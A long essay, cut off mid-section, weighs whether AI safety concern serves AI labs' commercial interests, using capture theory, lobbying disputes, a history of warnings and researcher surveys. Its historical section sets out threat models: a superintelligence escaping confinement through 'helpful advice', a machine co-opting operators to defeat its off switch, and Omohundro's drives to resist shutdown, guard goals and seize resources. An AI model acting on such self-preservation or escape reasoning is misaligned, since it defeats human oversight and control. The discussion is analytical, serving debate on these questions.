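# Is AI safety concern a product of the labs' commercial interests? The evidence from history, campaigns and lobbying

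## The capture charge and what would count as evidence for it

AI safety is the effort to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about harms ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to systems that escape human control, and some think human extinction is possible. Some of the loudest warnings come from labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others come from safety groups, organisations outside the labs that campaign or do research to reduce the danger.

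The capture charge is the claim that AI safety concern serves the labs' commercial interests, or even that the labs created it for that purpose. The usual argument is that frightening talk moves legislators to write rules that a lab with billions in revenue can afford to comply with and a startup cannot, which leaves the lab with fewer competitors. Proving the charge would not show that AI is safe, because a danger can be real even if companies profit from the fear of it, as smoke alarm companies do with fire. But it would give lawmakers good reason to distrust the particular rules that labs ask for.

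### Rules that keep rivals out, and rules that never pass

The theory behind the charge goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries have reason to seek regulation because the state has a power to coerce that companies lack. Cash subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since 1938. He also cited truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana, where the railways were plainly involved. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those that served one station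 could carry 14,000.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which has since become the usual name for a regulated industry shaping public rules for its own benefit. Stigler's favourite case was the entry barrier, a cost that new or small firms must bear before they can compete with established ones. His theory doesn't explain well the cases where an industry benefits because rules never pass, or lose their expensive parts before they do. A 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, noted that industries have opposed new regulation too often to ignore.

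A self-interested lab lobbies for a law that would keep rivals out and against one that would mostly cost it money. If an accuser counts both support and opposition as proof of capture, nothing the lab does could refute the charge.

### Who makes the charge

The best-known accusation is against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder who heads its policy work, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark wrote of being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory, and 404 Media quoted a passage in which he called the technology "a real and mysterious creature". The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"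 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

The second sentence explains the timing. Axios reported in *New AI battle* (2025) that state rules were as much at issue as federal ones. The Decoder, in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, traced the dispute to SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would have preferred one federal standard, and had backed the state law only because the federal government was slow to act. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole industry.

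Sacks, by then out of the White House, repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the theory that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which drives out startups and open-source models. The DMV is the state office where American drivers queue for their licences, and Sacks expected AI models to face a similar queue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company tries to write proposals that slow the leading labs and favour smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions for firms below a set revenue or training budget. Kahn thought Sacks had posed a false choice, because food safety rules are probably easier on restaurant chains than on family restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

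Free-market writers make a more general case. In an essay for the economics site Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro discussed the 2023 Senate testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said his proposal for an agency to license large models meant "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson used Stigler's airline example in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), published in The Alpena News. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have repeatedly marvelled at a technology, become afraid of it and legislated, and that the new rules have entrenched incumbents.

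Critics of corporate power use the same vocabulary but want the opposite remedy. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) tells readers to treat the apocalyptic talk of AI chiefs as a "misdirection play". *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that President Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the rules. An essay in Tech Policy Press lists what this camp wants instead: bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on data collection and strong antitrust enforcement.

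Much of the left's evidence concerns rules that industry has stopped or softened. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest, which are all arguments against having rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation. Birhane and colleagues' count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Still, the count fits poorly with Sacks's picture of an industry that scares governments into regulating it.

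### Three claims under one name

Most arguments about the charge run together three claims that need different evidence.

The *invention claim* is that the labs made up the concern about AI safety. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took this to be Sacks's main point, namely that the whole AI safety conversation is one company's commercial tactic. Albergotti called it a convenient line for people who want AI to go faster.

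The *exploitation claim* is that other people hold the concern sincerely and the labs make use of them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues this and says explicitly that many safety advocates are sincere. It borrows a story from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet. In R Street's version, the safety advocates are the Baptists and the big labs are the bootleggers. The labs have a motive, on this account, because quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen about 80% since 2023 and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. This is a good explanation of why a lab might want protection, but it does not show that any lab has sought it, and R Street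 concludes only that capture "may be a rational strategy".

The *bias claim*, the mildest, is that people at the labs mean what they say, but their interests influence what they ask for. An executive who honestly fears AI may also sincerely believe that his own lab should stay at the frontier, that its testing methods are sound, and that the one clause in a bill that would cost it a fortune is badly drafted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says the process of regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt one".

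Showing that labs didn't invent the concern about AI safety would not show that they don't exploit it, and proof of bias inside a lab would not be evidence of bias in a safety group that takes no money from labs. Investors and individual employees also have their own interests. An employee with shares gains when the lab's value rises and may lose those shares by speaking out. Sacks accused one company, and extending his accusation to everyone who worries about AI requires much more evidence.

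Sincere concern and the three claims lead to different expectations about six things that outsiders can observe:

| What to look at | Sincere concern | Invention | Exploitation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings began | Before anyone could profit from them | After labs had products or investors to protect | Before the labs, which take them up once rules or rivals threaten | Before the labs, or among their founders |
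| Whom campaigns target | The most capable labs, friendly ones included | Startups and rivals, never the labs behind the story | Safety groups target labs; labs point at rivals | Safety groups target labs; each lab finds its rivals more reckless than itself |
| How strict the requested rules are, and whom they bind | Strict, and heaviest on the largest developers | Costly for newcomers, cheap for incumbents | Safety groups want strict rules for labs; labs want entry barriers | Labs want real duties that resemble what they already do |
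| How labs react to strict bills | Support, or objections to clauses that do not reduce risk | Support, if the burden falls on rivals | Warm words in public, and lobbying to weaken any bill that binds the lab | Support after amendments, with honest arguments against the costliest clauses |
| What costs advocates accept | Lost pay, shares, jobs or sales | None to speak of | Safety groups accept costs; labs do not | Labs accept costs that leave their position intact |
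| What gives way when profit and caution conflict | Profit, at least when the stakes are high | Caution | Caution at the labs, but not at safety groups | Usually caution, with a safety argument for why |

The invention claim is the easiest to disprove, since a solid body of warnings from before the labs existed would largely refute it. The exploitation and sincerity claims predict the same behaviour from safety groups, so good behaviour by those groups can't clear the labs of exploitation; only the labs' own conduct can. Exploitation and bias are the hardest pair to tell apart, because labs would favour themselves in both cases. Private documents would help, because a lab's internal messages would contradict its public warnings if it were exploiting the concern, but match them if it were biased.

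### How far an observation should move anyone

Hardly any real event fits one column and rules out the others. An event's strength as evidence depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than another does. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying someone's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the event.

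Here is an example in which every number is invented. A reader thinks it equally likely that a certain lab is sincere and that it exploits other people's concern, so the odds are 1 to 1. The lab then endorses a strict bill that would delay its products and expose it to lawsuits. Suppose a sincere lab would do this 30% of the time (sincere people also dislike lawsuits, and find fault with bills) and an exploiting lab 5% of the time. Then

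likelihood ratio = 0.30 / 0.05 = 6.

The odds of sincerity become 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, meaning that anyone who didn't hold the belief it expresses would lose a lot by doing it.

Suppose instead that the lab declines to endorse the bill. The ratio is then 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, and the chance that the lab is sincere falls only from 50% to 42%. With these numbers, an endorsement would be strong evidence of sincerity, but declining is only weak evidence against it. Critics who treat every refusal as proof of insincerity are therefore claiming too much.

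Now suppose the lab endorses a light rule that only requires it to publish a safety policy it has already written. If a sincere lab would do so 80% of the time and an exploiting lab 70%, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, and a reader's confidence that the lab is sincere rises only from 50% to 53%. Ten such endorsements would have a combined ratio of nearly 4 if they were independent, but one policy team with one strategy produces all ten, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

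A company's support for a light rule is weak evidence of its motives, because companies could publicly support the same rule for very different reasons. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked policy experts why AI companies sometimes call for regulation, and nearly everyone gave a different answer. One analyst thought that some companies do put public health and safety first. Grantmakers at a foundation suspected that large firms back rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to match its existing practices, so that it doesn't have to spend more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

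Exemptions for small firms look like better evidence, because a lab that wants to shut out startups has no reason to spare them. The exemptions Amodei cites therefore count against the entry-barrier story, but how much depends on the threshold, since a rule can exempt every small startup and still cover the two or three companies close enough to compete. Legislatures also favour small firms whether or not a lab has good motives. Stigler reported that under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%.

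### The standard of proof

None of this arithmetic settles when an accuser has earned the word "capture". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a bar for that. They define capture as a lasting pattern, in the writing of rules or in their enforcement, that favours the regulated industry at the public's expense, and the pattern must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their gold standard has three parts:

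- The accuser must say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could contradict.
- The accuser must show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest.
- The accuser must show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They insist on intent because an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, by a regulator's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. It is therefore very easy to find that a rule would help Anthropic, and that finding alone is weak evidence of capture.

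Carpenter and Moss's best cautionary example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be US attorney general. He advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had set up could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture. Some of the evidence offered in the AI debate is weaker than Olney's letter. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn. Even if Amodei did say it, it would be a boast or a forecast,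 and the accuser would still have to prove capture.

Carpenter and Moss set a very high standard for proving capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it in American history, and even there they question the evidence of what the airlines themselves did. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, but defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are now far more common. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made part of a rule worse but the rule still does net good. Carpenter has since described this range as a spectrum in ProMarket. If the labs' influence on a bill amounts only to weak capture, it is not a reason to scrap the bill.

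Accusers on both sides of the AI debate have trouble meeting this standard. Much of the argument is about bills that have not passed, and since these have not shifted policy, accusers can show at most an attempt at capture. People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

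Those interviews took place in January and February 2024 and are best read as a record of views at that time. The researchers spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but contacted nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy, but the majority worried that it would and that the result would be weak rules or none. Only three raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said AI developers had yet to make much money from their products, and the other said entry barriers matter little in a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The second has held up better, because a compliance office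 costs little compared with a billion-dollar training run.

The seventeen interviews show that early in 2024 informed outsiders expected the labs to fight rules more than to seek them, though a sample this small, chosen partly for convenience, cannot give reliable measurements. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, as we would expect if the exploitation claim were true. They doubted the sincerity of some accusers as well, noting that companies often allege capture when it suits their interests.

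Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, reverse the usual charge by arguing that safety language can work against regulation. They take two terms from the legal scholar Tim Wu. A mechanism of avoidance reduces the burden of an existing law, as when a firm trains on synthetic data and can then argue that privacy law does not apply. A mechanism of change influences future laws, and Yew and Judge place AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is, in this category. Labs have written voluntary policies that promise extra precautions once a test shows a certain level of capability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough for this purpose. But when binding rules are proposed, they describe the same tests as too immature to legislate on. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of risk evaluation was "nascent". In 2024 Amodei, responding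 to California's safety bill SB 1047, wrote that this nascency "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge describe the effect of such arguments but leave open whether the people making them are sincere. They do not say that the tests are useless. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, then, they have not shown capture, and the argument from immaturity may have been correct in 2023 and 2024. Amodei's sentence could be a sincere objection to writing bad tests into law or a self-serving objection to writing any tests into law. A lab's position on binding tests once the science has matured would be much better evidence of which reading is right.

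## Warnings about machine intelligence before the labs had products

The idea that machines might overtake people is far older than the AI labs, so the labs did not invent the concern about AI safety. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from December 2015. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins its timeline of the idea in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine. (lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an early safety group.) Novelists and playwrights returned to the theme after Butler. But scientists provide better evidence on whether commercial interests drove the concern, because we know who employed them and what they asked for.

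### Turing, Wiener and a reply from IBM

Alan Turing had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s and was working at the University of Manchester by 1951. That year, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should then "expect the machines to take control". In another 1951 warning, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he considered switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel "greatly humbled" even if that worked. He did not ask for laws or money. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article critical of alarm about AI, notes that he called the prospect "remote" and expected it, if it came at all, within a thousand years.

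Norbert Wiener was a mathematics professor at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) from a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In it, he argued that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but if the machine acts faster than they can follow, their criticism will come after the damage is done. He pointed to checkers (draughts) programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

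Wiener's second worry was that machines carry out instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game could win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend, if the scoring rules differed from the country's aims. Wiener therefore warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with what machines could do, and he rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to use new powers sooner.

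Within months, in September 1960, Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science*. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people have put into it. Samuel was one employee and may simply have been stating his honest view, but his article is some evidence against the idea that the computer industry saw frightening talk about machines as good for business.

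### Good's intelligence explosion

IBM, which sold computers, also gave the idea of an "explosion" of machine intelligence one of its first audiences. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, first described it in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He said that whether the result would be utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM also asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. It is hard to see what IBM could have gained from his warning, since Good proposed no rule that would have hurt a competitor.

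The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He gave his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a British research centre. His argument has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
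3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The weak point is step 4, because it matters how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine needs one year to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. If the next improvement is equally hard, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the whole endless series fits into

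1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2 years.

Physical limits would stop the series somewhere, but this is the explosion Good had in mind. If each improvement is instead twice as hard as the one before, the doubled speed only cancels the added difficulty, so every redesign takes a full year and progress is quick but steady. If each is three times as hard, progress slows. Good had no data on how quickly the difficulty would grow. He only guessed that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the budget would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

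Good wanted an ultra-intelligent machine built soon. He opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which people who cite him as a prophet of doom tend to leave out. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain".

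Good later became more worried. In 1970 he called for an association to study the implications of such machines, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. He also explained that an off switch might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note for an award that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat reports that nobody read the note out at the ceremony and that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed, so it can't have been marketing.

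### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought human extinction was one possible result. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

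Vinge considered three ways to prevent disaster and rejected them all. He argued that laws against building such machines would fail, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Sooner or later the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Finally, building in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

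He acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most experts believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before it closed the gap. He asked for more work on joining people and computers into effective teams, and said explicitly that he was not proposing less money for AI research.

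Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made computers and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products could copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials. He thought the only realistic option was relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He wanted inspections modelled on the biological weapons treaty but on a much larger scale, an oath for scientists, and whistleblowers willing to speak up "even at high personal cost".

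Markoff (2000), a press report on Joy's essay, described him as breaking ranks with a usually optimistic industry. Joy had a large personal stake in computing, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to think it made the world more dangerous. This is decent evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't overwhelming, because his company, Sun, sold workstations and servers, and a ban on self-replicating robots would have cost it little in 2000.

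These writers wanted different things. Good wanted the machine built early, Vinge wanted people to merge with it, and Joy wanted whole fields of research to stop. If an industry had planted their warnings, they would presumably have all asked for the same thing.

### The Singularity Institute and Bostrom

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complicates this history because its original purpose was to build a self-improving AI and bring the Singularity about quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky had been writing since the 1990s that the sooner the Singularity happened, the better. Over the next few years he decided that a superintelligent machine would not be kind by default, and the institute turned to working out how to make one safe.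 *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of "a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became interested in machine intelligence through studying human extinction. In a 2002 paper on what he called existential risks, written while he was teaching at Yale, he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, and urged societies to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. In a 2003 paper, written at Oxford, he introduced the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into them. He nevertheless concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, because if built with great care it could protect them from other dangers,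 such as nanotechnology. He was much more cautious in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), written while he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which he called for serious research on how to control such a system before anyone built one.

Critics find it most suspicious that today's labs say both that AI could kill everyone and that careful people should hurry to build it, but this combination of views also predates the labs. Good held it in 1965 and Bostrom published a version of it in 2003, when neither had a company to promote. Still, it suits a lab's interests very well. If labs were exploiting this tradition, we would expect them to adopt that combination and ignore Joy's demand for relinquishment, which goes against those interests.

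### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, supplied the other argument that later warnings rely on. Edge's *Steve Omohundro* describes his organisation, Self-Aware Systems, as a think tank working to make intelligent technologies beneficial. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) is about machines with harmless goals, and his favourite example was a robot that plays chess. In a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he went through the reasoning in roughly this order:

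1. The robot chooses whichever actions best serve its goal of playing good chess.
2. A change to its own software affects everything it does from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. A robot that can edit itself will remove such flaws, and will end up acting as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.
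4. A future version with a different score would work against the present goal, so the robot protects the score from change.
5. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it resists being switched off.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot tries to get more of them, and nothing in the goal of playing chess tells it to care who gets hurt.

None of this requires the robot to feel fear or malice. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He admitted exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

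Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside them, so more computing power would never lead it to guard its plug. This is correct about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's argument requires a system that can represent the wider world, including itself, and choose actions in it. The objection is much weaker against a robot that moves around a building. An article in Scientific American later illustrated the point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Step 3 is also open to doubt, since making all of a system's preferences consistent might take too many resources, and Omohundro himself made the step conditional on the resources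 required.

Omohundro's requests were mild. He wanted designers to build human values into their systems, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) rejected the suggestion that people shouldn't build autonomous systems at all ("Of course not!"). He had seen no evidence that giving them good goals was extremely hard. Even so, he recalled, people at his lectures stood up "red in the face" to shout that economics does not describe intelligence.

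### How AI researchers took it

Most of the field was uninterested rather than angry. In 1965, Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the intelligence explosion. Joy complained that people who knew about the dangers told him his worries were nothing new and then dropped the subject.

The AI profession first officially examined the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers, which met at Asilomar, California. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and expressed some concern that public alarm might hold the field back. The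 panel members played down the danger even though they were among those with the most to gain from AI's prestige and funding, and some worked for companies.

Attitudes had changed by January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a new safety group, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. The letter proposed no licences or other rules that could have kept a competitor out. But because lab founders signed it, it can't serve as evidence from before the labs. Neither can Bostrom's 2014 book, and the evidence that clearly predates the labs ends around 2009.

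Many outsiders remained unconvinced. In 2015, *Mocking AI Panic* complained that pundits had usually overstated AI's progress since Turing's day, a reasonable complaint five years before GPT-3.

### What surveys of researchers found

Since 2016, a series of large surveys has asked published AI researchers about extreme outcomes. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

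| Year of survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third. Answers varied with the wording of the question. In 2023, the median estimate was 5% among people asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% among those asked for the chance that humans failing to control AI would cause it. Depending on the question, between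 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The 2022 survey finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and the 2023 survey took place after a year of intense publicity that included warnings from the heads of several labs. The median stayed at 5%. If lab marketing were the source of researchers' worry, the median should have risen. This test is crude, because 5% is the sort of round number people choose when they mean "small but not negligible", and a median can stay the same while the answers above and below it change. The share who wanted society to put more priority on AI safety research did rise, from 48% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and about 70% in 2023, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT.

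These surveys have weaknesses. About five in six of the people invited to the two later rounds did not answer, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The organisers came largely from groups that already took the risk seriously. The headline figures combine company employees with academics, so they can't show whether people on a lab's payroll answer differently.

Researchers may have given these answers without accepting the arguments of Good and Omohundro. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the pattern Omohundro described, and the experts who worried least tended to know least about such concepts. The sample was small, but the results suggest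 that many researchers who worry about AI didn't get the idea from the safety movement's texts, and that many who dismiss those texts haven't read them.

### What an early date can prove

Warnings about machine intelligence began nearly sixty years before DeepMind existed, so the claim that the labs invented the concern is literally false. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to protect. But the early dates don't show whether companies now raise the concern sincerely or exploit it, since we would expect early warnings in either case. An executive who wants a licensing rule can quote Good accurately whatever the motive.

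The age of an idea is also weak evidence about the people who repeat it now. MIT paid Wiener's salary, but that has no bearing on who pays a campaigner in 2026.

A sceptic can add that the early warnings achieved little. Nobody influential took up Good's 1970 proposal for an association, the AAAI panel set the matter aside, and for its first decade the Singularity Institute was a tiny organisation that few AI researchers had heard of. Then Musk recommended Bostrom's book to his followers in 2014 and gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, and within a few years governments were listening. On this view, the labs and their investors chose an existing argument from among many worries about technology because it suited them, and without their money it would have stayed on internet forums.

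The sceptic is right about the sequence, and money surely helped, but AI also improved dramatically in the same years. From 2012 neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech, which would have made the old warnings more persuasive even if no billionaire had cared. Because the money and the progress arrived together, we can't work out from the timing alone how much each contributed. The surveys are some evidence against the sceptic's view. By 2016 half of the researchers who replied already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and few of them can have depended on safety donors for a living.

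The sceptic's account also assumes that wealthy technology donors all have the same interests. A donor to AI risk research who owns shares in a lab might gain a great deal when a safety bill burdens that lab's rivals, but a donor with no stake in any lab gains nothing. The strength of the sceptic's reply therefore depends on how many of the people who funded the warnings also funded the labs.

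## Founders, money and staff shared by the safety movement and the labs

Several of the people who funded the early warnings also funded the labs, which is the best evidence for the charge that the labs' commercial interests have captured the safety movement. Safety donors were among the first investors in DeepMind and Anthropic, and a foundation that funds safety groups gave OpenAI $30 million while it was still purely a nonprofit. People have also moved back and forth between the labs and the groups that criticise or test them, and some of them have shared houses or married each other.

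### DeepMind's first backers

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, belonged to the small circle that took Yudkowsky and Bostrom seriously. He finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute awarded him $10,000 for his work. The thesis ends by arguing that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

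In August 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. They were also looking for money. The investor Peter Thiel was then the institute's main donor, and Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's venture capital fund became DeepMind's first large backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another donor to the institute, also invested.

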